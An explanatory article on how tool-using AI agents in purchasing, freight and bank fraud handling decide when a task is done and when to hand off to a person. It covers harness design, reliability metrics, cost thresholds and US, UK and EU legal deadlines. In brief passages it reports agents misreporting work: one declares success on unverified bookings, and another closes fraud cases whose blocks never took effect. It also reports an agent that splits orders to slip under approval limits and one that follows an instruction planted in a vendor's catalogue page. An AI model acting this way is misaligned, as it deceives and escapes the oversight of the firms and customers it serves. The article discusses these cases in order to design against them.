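# When an AI agent's task is done and when a person takes over: tool-using agents in procurement, logistics and fraud handling

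## What an agent in an operational workflow does, and what has to be decided before it runs

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until something stops the loop. Companies connect agents to the systems they use to buy goods, book transport and investigate suspicious payments. Mistakes can lead to wrong purchase orders or wrongly blocked bank cards, and days may pass before anyone notices. So before an agent starts, someone at the company has to decide which systems it may access, what it must remember, what counts as finished and when a person takes over.

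A single purchase can illustrate most of the ideas. A firm uses an agent to turn purchase requests into orders, and it requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. A warehouse supervisor asks for 40 handheld barcode scanners at $450 each, a total of $18,000.

### How the loop handles one purchase

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeating steps: plan, act and observe. For the scanners, the loop runs roughly like this. The model receives the supervisor's request and a list of tools, which are functions it can call. It calls one to look up stock, and the result shows three spare scanners. It calls others to fetch the contract price, the vendor's status and the remaining budget. These are all read tools, which return information without changing anything. The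 model then produces a call to a write tool, "create purchase order", with the vendor, quantity and price filled in. A write tool changes something outside the agent, in this case the firm's purchasing system. This is the system of record, the database the firm treats as the official account of what it has ordered.

The model cannot place the order itself; it only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, reads that text and either runs the call or rejects it. The harness also runs the loop, stores what has happened so far and enforces limits. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness because a proposed action is not yet an executed one. Here the harness compares $18,000 with the $10,000 limit, holds the order, saves the agent's progress and sends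 the manager a request. The manager approves the next morning. The harness then places the order and passes the order number back to the model, which looks the order up and writes to the supervisor.

### The four decisions

Guo and colleagues place tool access, stored state, stopping rules and approval checks in the harness. A firm can therefore change its decision about any of these four without changing the model.

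The company has to choose which tools the agent gets. The scanner agent needs to read stock levels, contracts and budgets, and to create purchase orders. It does not need to add vendors to the vendor list or record that goods have arrived, and leaving out those tools prevents their misuse. An agent can still misuse a tool it is permitted to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a manufacturer's agent, allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees, places forty bad ones. Its identity is valid, its role permits every call and it acts during business hours, but the instruction to order came from a vendor's catalogue page, not the buyer. Rules about who may open which system cannot catch this, so the company also needs a rule that checks who requested each order, what it buys and at what price.

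The harness must also save the task's state, the facts that must survive from one step to the next, because a language model keeps no reliable record of its own. While the scanner request waits overnight, the saved record must hold the vendor, the quantity, the price and the fact that no order exists yet. If the harness crashes after it sends the order but before it saves the order number, a restarted agent could buy 40 more scanners.

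Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, list what a harness should record for every action that changes something:

- the identity and authority under which the agent acted
- the policy rule that applied, and its verdict
- the budget, vendor list and approval status at that moment
- the exact parameters of the action
- the approval, or the exception that replaced it
- the resulting order number or transaction number
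- a link to the full log of the run

The list draws on 24 sources and a worked procurement scenario, not an experiment, so it is a design proposal. One failure variant shows why the list is useful. The harness saves an approval token but does not tie it to a person or to the state of the budget, so nobody can later prove that the purchase was acceptable, even if it was.

The remaining two decisions are the completion condition and the handoff rule. The completion condition is the test the task must pass before it counts as done. The handoff rule sets when the agent stops and a person takes over the decision or the task. Some papers call this handoff escalation. For example, if the vendor has discontinued the scanner and the replacement needs different warehouse software, the agent should leave the choice to a person.

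### What "done" can mean

In the weakest sense, "done" means that the model stopped. Some frameworks end a run when the model makes no further tool call, and others when it outputs an agreed marker. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared these two configurations. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls such signals easy to produce and weakly grounded. A model can output the word DONE, or a second model can judge the answer plausible, but neither signal identifies the evidence that the task is done.

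A success message from the tool is better evidence, but it can also be misleading. A web request may go through normally while the reply contains an error such as "vendor blocked". This is one of the eight faults in Liu's tests.

Checking the system of record is stronger still. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a postcondition, a true-or-false test on the state of the system after the action. For an invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A check that only looks for the row will pass a half-finished write. For the scanners, the postcondition would require exactly one order, with the approved vendor, for 40 units, at $18,000. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a test environment for business workflows, counts a run as successful only if the final database holds every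 required change and no incorrect extra ones, so a duplicate order fails. Someone who knows the business has to write a test for each kind of task. A test can also report a failure when the action succeeded. If a new order takes a minute to appear, a check after ten seconds will report that it is missing.

After the order is placed, the scanners still have to arrive, and the vendor may ship 38. When the invoice comes, the firm should pay it only if it matches both the order and what the warehouse received. A purchasing clerk might reasonably call the job done when the order goes out, the supervisor when the boxes arrive, and the accountant when the order, receiving record and invoice agree. The completion condition has to specify one of these events. If it specifies a late one, the system must keep the agent's state for weeks.

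An agent's report can differ from the actual state of the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, scores separately whether the task is complete in the world and whether the agent's closing statement matches. An agent may finish the work and fail to recognise it, which in purchasing could lead to a second order. It may also report completion when the system of record shows otherwise, which is a false success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) records a case in which an agent described a flight reservation page it had never captured, then created two real calendar events marked "confirmed", although nobody had verified the booking. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a supervisor discarding the old scanners based only on the agent's message.

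A freight booking can go wrong at the same points. The container can stay on the quay because the ship is full, even though the carrier's system accepted the request and the shipper's transport system shows a booking. Weeks later, the carrier's invoice may include a charge that was not in the quote.

An agent handling a fraud alert on a card payment can write a convincing case note and close the case even though the block it requested never takes effect in the core banking system. The bank's records can show that the case is closed and the card blocked, but not whether the payment was fraudulent, a difficulty that purchasing mostly lacks. The bank may learn whether it was fraud only when the customer complains, or never.

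### How a task can properly end

Completion is one acceptable ending among several. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the definition of a task includes the requested change and, separately, a test of whether the outcome was acceptable under the task's policy. An instruction to update a record only if nobody else has changed it can correctly end in a safe abort. For the scanner request, the endings are these:

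- Completed: the completion condition holds.
- Refused: the request breaks a rule, for example because the supervisor no longer has authority to buy equipment.
- Waiting: the manager has not answered. The task is still open, and the harness needs a date on which to send a reminder or give up.
- Handed off: a person now owns the task and has the information to continue it.
- Failed: the purchasing system is down or the agent has used up its allowed steps. A proper failure includes an accurate account of what has already taken effect.

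A harness that has only two outcomes, "done" and "not done", loses these differences and makes a correct refusal look like an error. Liu's design similarly separates unfinished tasks from stuck agents. A failed completion check returns "continue", and a different rule determines whether the agent is stuck, because the agent may still be able to find the missing evidence.

### Controls that agents inherit

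Firms had rules about who may spend money long before they had agents. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), written for local governments, sets out the usual controls. Each approver has a dollar limit, and the guide advises against circulating the list of limits widely because a forger could use it. It also recommends separation of duties, meaning that different people should approve orders and payments, record them, handle the goods or cheques, and reconcile the bank account. Before payment, staff do a three-way match, comparing quantities and prices on the order, the receiving document and the invoice. If the warehouse receives 38 scanners and the vendor bills for 40, the match reveals a $900 difference.

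Purchasing software often includes these controls already. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* explains how to make the company's purchasing system require approval for invoices with discrepancies. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* makes an exception for services and repairs, which need no receiving document because no goods are delivered. An agent that handles both goods and services therefore needs two completion conditions.

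An agent can follow the wording of each control and still defeat its purpose. If it splits an order for 40 scanners into two orders of 20, each costs $9,000 and falls under the limit, so the check has to add up related orders. An agent with credentials to order, record receipt and approve payment combines duties that the firm deliberately gave to different people. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, adds that whoever can change an AI system's settings should not also approve its output. Koch and Wellbrock note that a procurement agent can complete its task and still violate approval policy. The final database shows the same correct order for 40 scanners whether or not the manager saw the request, so the completion condition can detect the violation only if it also covers the approval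 record.

The manager's approval is an approval gate, a point where a person must approve a specific action before the agent carries it out and continues. The agent keeps the task at an approval gate but gives it up in a handoff. COSO describes an agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. The agent hands off every other case to a queue for human review, with enough context for the reviewer to decide.

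A gate and a handoff need different information. A gate needs the exact action, and the approval should cover only that action. If the price rises to $480 overnight, the order comes to $19,200, which the manager has not approved. A handoff needs the history of the task, because the person takes over partway through. Confusing them also causes problems. Koch and Wellbrock describe a policy that blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. The agent refuses when it should pass the request to someone who can authorize an exception.

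### Reliability and pass^k

Handling the scanner request correctly once shows that an agent can do it, but not that it is reliable. Reid and colleagues define reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

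The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged across tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several versions and keep one that works, but not a purchasing department, which cannot place several orders and keep only the best.

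If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is θ^k. At a 90% success rate, pass^8 is about 43%, while pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is above 99.99%. Reaching a pass^8 of 90% would require a success rate of 98.7% per attempt. The same calculation applies to the steps within a task if one failed step ruins the whole task. At 99% success per step, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90% for ten steps and 61% for fifty. Long unsupervised runs therefore require very high reliability at each step, and surveys find that most deployed agents take only a few steps alone.

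To estimate pass^k, *τ-bench* runs each task repeatedly and computes the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, that share is 9 out of 45, or 20%, compared with the 43% from raising the 90% success rate to the eighth power. The estimate is correct on average but rough for any one task, so the number of runs matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which used ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticizes many papers for reporting only first-attempt success, too often from a single run.

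Both calculations simplify by assuming independence, but the steps in a task affect one another. An agent that reads its order back may catch and correct a wrong quantity, which would make the true figure better than the multiplication suggests. An agent that picks the wrong vendor record at step two carries the mistake into every later step, and Reid and colleagues warn that early errors compound in this way. Separate attempts can also share a cause of failure, such as an outdated price list that spoils every scanner order that week.

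Two agents can each have an overall success rate of 90% across ten kinds of purchase but differ in how consistently they handle each kind. If the first succeeds 90% of the time on every kind, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, is 43%. If the second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the firm can send the tenth kind of purchase to a person every time.

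## The cost calculation behind a handoff

The simplest handoff rule sends every task of a given kind to a person. But tasks of the same kind differ in difficulty, and a bank that sends every fraud alert to an analyst saves no work. A firm can instead decide case by case, using the cost of a review, the cost of a wrong action and the probability that the agent is right.

### The threshold and its proof

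DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the calculation for an agent that makes a yes-or-no decision. Handing off costs c_l, the value of the reviewer's time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, where c_w is larger than c_l. Let p be the probability that the agent is right. Their first theorem is that a single threshold, 1 − c_l/c_w, minimizes the expected cost, provided that the agent knows p accurately. The proof takes two lines:

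- Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and handing off costs c_l.
- Handing off is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a bank's software has held a card payment, and the agent concludes that the payment is genuine and should be released. An analyst's review costs $12, for 15 minutes at $48 an hour. (*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also calculates the cost of review as time multiplied by hourly pay.) Releasing a fraudulent payment costs $300. The threshold is 1 − 12/300, or 96%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a $24 review and a $600 loss would give the same threshold.

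Suppose releasing a payment wrongly costs $300 and having a person review it costs $12. If the agent has a 97% chance of being right, releasing the payment costs 3% of $300, or $9 on average. That is less than the cost of the review, so the agent should release it. At 94%, releasing costs $18 on average, so the agent should hand off to a person.

### What biased confidence costs

The agent can only estimate p. If it is 94% accurate on some group of alerts but estimates 97%, it releases them all without review. Over 1,000 such alerts, about 60 releases would be wrong, costing the bank $18,000, while reviewing every alert at $12 each would have cost $12,000.

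The second theorem of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju covers an agent whose estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount. The expected cost rises with the size of that bias, in either direction. An agent that adds three points to every estimate behaves like an accurate agent with a threshold of 93% instead of 96%. It releases alerts between 93% and 96% that it should hand off, but handles the rest correctly. The loss is $9 on an alert at 93%, $6 at 94% and almost nothing just under 96%. Doubling the bias doubles both the width of this band and the average loss inside it, so the total loss quadruples if alerts are spread evenly across confidence levels. An agent that underestimates itself by three points requests unnecessary reviews, such as paying $12 to review a 97% alert that it could have released at an expected cost of $9.

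Real errors in confidence vary from case to case, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found both overconfidence and underconfidence among the models they tested. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a study of small models that pass work to larger ones, gives a bound that allows for this variation. At the break-even threshold, the extra cost per case is at most c_w multiplied by the average gap between estimated and true confidence. For the bank, an average gap of three percentage points adds at most $9 per alert.

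### Reviewers who make mistakes, and reviewers who are busy

So far the formula holds only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected cost of handing off is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors, c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. Setting this equal to the expected cost of acting gives Shaikh's threshold for a final decision, q − c_l/c_w. For an analyst who errs 2% of the time, the threshold is 0.98 − 0.04, or 94%. For the alert at 94%, acting and handing off now have the same expected cost, $18.

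This calculation assumes the analyst is equally reliable on every alert, but the alerts that confuse an agent may also confuse an analyst. In Shaikh's test on 257 programming tasks, a larger model solved 81% overall but only 54 of the 97 that a smaller model had failed. A bank should measure its analysts' accuracy on the alerts the agent would hand off. If they are right on 90% of those, the threshold drops to 86%.

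Analysts also have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second cost to the review cost in the formula, the expected future cost of putting one more case in the queue. Suppose that at a busy hour one more review delays other alerts at a cost of $9. The review then costs $21, and the threshold for an error-free analyst falls from 96% to 93%. The agent should now release a 94% alert that it would have handed off on a quiet morning. Wang and Rachev (2026), who use fraud teams as an example in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this extra cost the shadow price of capacity. It is hard to compute because it affects which cases get a review and how long each review takes, and these determine the length of the queue, which in turn determines the price. *Queue & AI* (2026) solves for the price and the queue together.

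No price assigned to a handoff can make up for giving a team more work than it can do. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states that cases must reach the queue more slowly than the reviewers together can clear them. For example, five analysts who each clear 32 alerts a day can handle 160 a day. If 1,000 alerts arrive daily, the agent has to hand off fewer than 16% of them. At 20%, the backlog grows by 40 alerts a day.

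Wang and Rachev also model what happens when fraudsters change tactics, so that an alert scored at 97% should really be scored at 94%. The bank then needs more reviews just as the queue is filling up. They prove that past a certain combination of workload and lost accuracy, no threshold keeps both errors and waiting times within limits.

### Two kinds of error, and errors nobody can undo

Suppose the agent can also block payments, and blocking a good customer costs the bank $60 in lost business and complaints. Let f be the probability of fraud. Releasing costs $300 × f on average, blocking costs $60 × (1 − f), and review by an error-free analyst costs $12. The agent should release the payment when f is below 4%, block it when f is above 80% and hand off everything in between. It needs 96% confidence to release but only 80% to block, because wrongly blocking a payment costs less than wrongly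 releasing one.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived such pairs of thresholds for any set of costs and named fraud detection as a use. The middle zone can disappear, as it did in Tortorella's test on diabetes diagnoses, where four of the seven cost combinations left no case worth rejecting. For the bank, this happens once a review costs $50, because the cheaper of releasing and blocking then never costs more than a review.

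c_w is higher when an action is irreversible. If the bank can usually recover a wrongly released card payment, the mistake may cost $60 on average, and the threshold for release is 80%. For an instant transfer of $3,000 that nobody can recall, the threshold is 99.6%. With 97% confidence in both cases, the agent should release the card payment and hand off the transfer. The model in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes final actions from those the user can still correct. The agent also learns from a correction, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time to make one. If the warehouse opens its boxes of scanners three weeks after delivery, the return period may already be over.

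### When a question beats both

Sometimes asking a third person can settle the matter at lower cost than sending it to a reviewer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for when to ask. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out now. It then estimates how well the best action after each possible answer would turn out, and averages these results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the second estimate minus the first, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

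For the alert at 94%, releasing costs $18 and review by an error-free analyst costs $12. Suppose the agent can text the cardholder at a cost of $1, including the annoyance. Half of cardholders reply, truthfully, and the agent hands off the rest. Asking then costs $1 plus half of $12, or $7, which is less than either alternative. For an alert at 99.5%, releasing costs only $1.50. Asking costs $1 plus half of $1.50, or $1.75, because the agent would still release the payment whenever nobody replied.

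Asking a question is useful when someone knows the missing fact, such as whether the cardholder made the purchase or which scanner the supervisor meant. It helps less when the case requires expertise. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best question is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that matters to the decision, which is not necessarily the one the agent is least sure about. For example, a purchasing agent may have no idea which colour of scanner the supervisor prefers but be 90% sure that the model works with the warehouse software. It should still ask about the software, because compatibility matters more to the decision.

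Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. But the language model supplied the probabilities itself, so an overconfident model would still ask too few questions.

### One more step before deciding

An agent handling an alert can also look something up before it decides. Suppose it is 90% sure that a payment is genuine. Releasing the payment costs $30 on average, and handing it to an analyst costs $18, including the expected cost of the analyst's 2% error rate. For 50 cents, the agent can check the merchant's history, which looks clean for 95% of genuine payments and 20% of fraudulent ones.

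The history will look clean 87.5% of the time. The agent's confidence then rises to 97.7%, and releasing the payment costs $6.86 on average. Otherwise its confidence falls to 36%, and it hands off the payment for $18. The average cost, including the lookup, is $8.75, less than half the cost of handing off immediately. The check leaves the agent's average confidence at 90%, but it saves money by separating payments that are safe to release from those that need an analyst.

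With many possible steps, deciding when to stop gathering evidence becomes an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh solves it backwards from the last step, where the agent compares the cost of handing off with the cost of acting. At each earlier step, the agent compares the cost of handing off now with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of making the best choices after that. Shaikh proves that the best policy is again a threshold on confidence, though the threshold can change from step to step. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed.

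In Shaikh's simulation of 40,000 tasks with up to 40 steps each, the best threshold for handing off stayed between 2% and 8% until the final step, when it jumped to 75%. While more evidence costs little, an agent should hand off early only if success looks very unlikely. The optimal rule handed off 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, at lower cost than a rule that ignored the value of further evidence, which handed off 68% and reached 93.4%. A single constant threshold, tuned in advance, reached 95.8%, so a firm could get most of the benefit without computing the optimal rule.

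All this assumes that waiting does no harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* stresses that a warning is useful only while recovery is still possible. An agent can therefore keep investigating with its read tools, but it must decide whether to hand off before it makes a write call it cannot reverse.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The threshold is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name an unclear one. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives Chow's optimal rule, known as the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when one class has a probability above 1 − c. For the bank, c is $12 divided by $300, or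 0.04, which gives the same 96% threshold.

Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, so Tortorella considered it rarely usable as it stands. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For cases where the costs are unknown, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces the cost formula with limits that the user sets on the reject rates.

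Chow's reject option does not specify who takes the rejected case. Researchers working on learning to defer, a field that grew from about 2018, train a system to predict whether the machine or a particular person is more likely to be right on each case. This creates a staffing problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud team in which one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, so the method sends that analyst every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) estimate each analyst's chance of error and then assign alerts to minimize the total cost within everyone's workload limit. Their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average in tests with simulated teams of nine analysts.

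### When a fixed limit is better

A rule such as "always hand off orders above $10,000" doesn't account for the agent's confidence, and it matches the cost formula only under narrow conditions. Suppose a review costs $12 and a wrong order costs 12% of its price in return fees and delays. If the agent has a 99% chance of being right on every order, the expected loss from acting without review reaches $12 at an order price of $10,000. At 95% accuracy the limit should be $2,000, and at 99.9% it should be $100,000.

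When the agent's accuracy varies between orders, a single dollar limit means some orders are reviewed unnecessarily and others skip a review they need. On a routine $18,000 reorder that the agent gets right 99.9% of the time, letting it act would cost $2.16 on average, so the review wastes almost $10. On a doubtful $9,000 order that it gets right 95% of the time, letting it act costs $54 on average, but the order is under the limit and goes through without review.

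The limit helps because the harness can enforce it from the price alone, however confident the agent is. Suppose the agent reports 99.9% confidence on all its $18,000 orders but is right only 90% of the time on some of them. Acting on one of those without review costs $216 on average, and a review that catches every mistake saves $204 of that. If more than about one order in 22 is of this kind, reviewing them all is cheaper than trusting the agent.

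Shaikh's simulation shows how a confidence rule fails in such cases. When 30% of the tasks that the small model would get wrong produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handoff rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the new errors looked like safe cases. A planted instruction can have the same effect in purchasing, since an order copied from a vendor's web page may look clear to the agent.

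A firm may also lack the data to find out whether an agent's confidence is accurate. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it hands the case off, so an overconfident agent, by keeping cases, prevents the feedback that would correct it. Similarly, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* points out that a bank that declines a payment never learns whether it was fraudulent. Saketos and colleagues respond by using a cautiously low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews come in. If 49 of the first 50 reviews confirm the agent, the plain estimate is 98%, but their formula gives about 71% for a planned run of 50,000 cases. At the same success rate, the estimate would reach the bank's 96% threshold after about 2,100 reviews, which would cost roughly $25,000 in analysts' time.

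That evidence is impractical to collect for rare and very large losses. If a wrong transfer costs $1 million and a review costs $12, the threshold is 99.9988%, or about one error in 83,000 transfers. A bank would need about 250,000 checked transfers without an error to be 95% sure that an agent meets this threshold. A fixed rule is the better choice for such losses.

Firms can use both methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule under which the agent hands off if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under that rule, a person sees the $18,000 reorder because of its price and the doubtful $9,000 order because of the agent's low confidence.

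## Completion deadlines and human decisions required by law

The cost formula applies only where a firm is free to choose. For some tasks, the law sets what the firm must finish, by what date, or who must decide. A US bank cannot close a customer's fraud complaint just because its agent is 99% confident. A vendor cannot hold a federal agency to an order that no authorised official made.

### Disputed transfers in the United States

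Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts. Its *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official commentary, sets the timetable for complaints about wrong amounts, missing transfers and unauthorized transfers. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count a transfer as unauthorized if a thief made it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by trickery.

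The bank's deadline to investigate starts running when the customer gives notice, orally or in writing, within 60 days of the account statement that first shows the error. The notice counts even without an account number if the bank can identify the account, and the bank may not delay its investigation to wait for a signed statement. Telling a bank's chat agent "I never sent this $450" may therefore start the deadline, but only asking whether a payment went through does not. If the bank accepts notices only at a particular number or address, it needs a procedure for referring the customer there, and the chat agent has to follow it.

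The bank then has 10 business days to determine whether an error occurred. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first credits the disputed amount to the customer's account (provisional credit). The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases from merchants, transfers initiated outside the US states and territories, and transfers within 30 days of an account's first deposit. For those new accounts, the 10-business-day limit also rises to 20 business days.

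The table shows what these duties require before work on the $450 transfer is complete. The customer gives notice on Monday 1 June 2026. The bank needs the longer period and reaches its decision on Friday 10 July.

| What the bank's records must show | Latest date |
|---|---|
| A provisional credit of $450 plus any interest due; the bank may withhold up to $50 in some cases of unauthorized transfer | 15 June |
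| A notice to the customer giving the amount and date of the credit, with full use of the money during the investigation | 17 June, if the credit came on 15 June |
| A decision on whether an error occurred | 16 July |
| If there was an error: a final correction, including interest and any fees the error caused | 13 July |
| A report of the result to the customer, including notice that the credit is now final, if it is | 15 July |
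| If there was no error: a written explanation that mentions the customer's right to request the documents the bank relied on | 15 July |
| If the bank takes the credit back: a notice of the date and amount, and a promise to honour cheques and preauthorized payments for five business days without charge | When it debits the account |

The harness can test most of these rows by comparing timestamps in the core banking system with the messages sent. A case note reading "resolved" satisfies none of them. The test matters legally because a bank has no further duties when a customer raises the same error again only if it fully complied the first time, without skipping a row.

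Timestamps cannot show that the investigation was adequate, so someone still has to judge whether the agent looked far enough. If the bank has no agreement with the third party involved, the commentary forbids it to review only the payment instructions when other information in its own records could help, such as the account's recent history or the payee's location.

Under the commentary, the bank can also skip the investigation and make a final correction in the amount the customer claims, as long as it meets the other requirements. If a review costs $12 and the customer disputes a $10 transfer, an agent authorized to refund small claims can finish the task lawfully and more cheaply than an analyst. The bank would still want a limit on repeat claims.

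Banks have missed these deadlines without agents being involved. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes examiners finding banks that took more than 10 business days and gave the provisional credit late or not at all. Other banks left out the interest. The article gives no failure rate, and the regulation's deadlines don't show how often a person or an agent will meet them.

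The timetable could change for some accounts. The CFPB's spring agenda includes amending the 2016 rule on prepaid accounts, according to the law firm Venable (2026), but the plan is at the earliest stage of rulemaking and is not binding.

### Suspicious activity reports

The same alert can start a second task with a different deadline. US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury Department. The federal regulation *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) gives them 30 calendar days after they first detect facts that may justify a report. If the bank has not identified a suspect, the limit is 60 days. For violations that need immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement at once. It must keep the report and the supporting documents for five years.

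The date of "initial detection" is less clear when an agent does the research. BankersOnline's *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock* gives an example in which software flags an account, an officer cannot tell whether the activity is suspicious, and an investigator concludes after ten days of research that it is. The 30 days run from the investigator's conclusion, not from the automated flag. An agent can do the investigator's research overnight and write "no lawful purpose found" in the file. If that file waits two weeks for an analyst, a cautious bank would count those two weeks toward the 30 days. The example predates such agents, so it does not settle whether the bank has to.

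The bank must also keep the report's existence secret from the people involved. But Regulation E requires it to give customers a written explanation when it denies their claims. An agent that handles both tasks in one conversation could disclose the report while explaining the denial. It is safer to give the agent that writes to customers no access to the report or to any tool that can read it.

### Scam victims in the United Kingdom

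Regulation E generally does not protect customers who were deceived into sending the money themselves. The UK has required banks to reimburse such customers since October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains the scheme, which covers "authorised push payments" between UK accounts. That document is guidance, and the regulator's legal instruments prevail over it. *FPS Rules clarification* (2024) quotes the binding paragraph, which requires the sending bank to reimburse the victim within five business days of the claim unless the bank uses the "stop the clock" provision.

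The bank can stop the clock only while it waits for information it has requested for one of these purposes:

- to assess the claim, with information from the victim or the receiving bank
- to verify that a claims management company is acting legitimately
- to assess whether the victim is vulnerable
- to follow up evidence that the claimant is committing fraud
- to trace a scam that passed through several payment firms

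The five-day clock stops when the bank sends the request and resumes when the answer arrives. If an agent asks the receiving bank for evidence after two business days and gets a reply eight business days later, it has three business days left. Waiting for one of the bank's own analysts is not a listed reason to pause the clock, so a backlog in the review queue uses up the five days. The bank must also close the claim by the end of the 35th business day, and pauses do not extend that deadline. The saved state must therefore include both clocks and the reason for each pause.

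The sending bank must also notify the receiving bank within two hours of getting the claim and give the customer written reasons whether it pays or refuses. It can deduct up to £100, and reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim. It can refuse if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but it has to prove the negligence. If the customer's vulnerability played a part in the scam, the bank can't refuse for gross negligence or deduct the £100. An agent can approve a clear claim with little legal risk, but a refusal requires judging one person's circumstances, and the customer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

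In the scheme's first ten months, payment firms closed 83% of claims within five business days and returned 88% of the money lost to scams it covered, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. In the year to March 2026, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The figures do not separate claims that software handled from those that staff handled, and firms may have decided a claim wrongly even if they closed it on time.

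The 35-day limit may change. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a consultation for December 2026 on claims that firms cannot resolve in that time, and a decision for May 2027. If the limit changes, a harness that hard-codes it would need an update.

### When the law gives the decision to a person

None of these timetables requires a human to decide, but in the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sometimes does. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An agent that closes someone's account as fraudulent probably makes such a decision, while a bank that holds a card payment for ten minutes probably does not.

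There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to the regulation's preamble, an authorising law may cover fraud prevention. Where a bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In those cases, if the customer asks for a person, the agent has to hand over the case however confident it is.

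A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an analyst click "confirm" on whatever the agent recommends. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay and supplied the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not count as having decided and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

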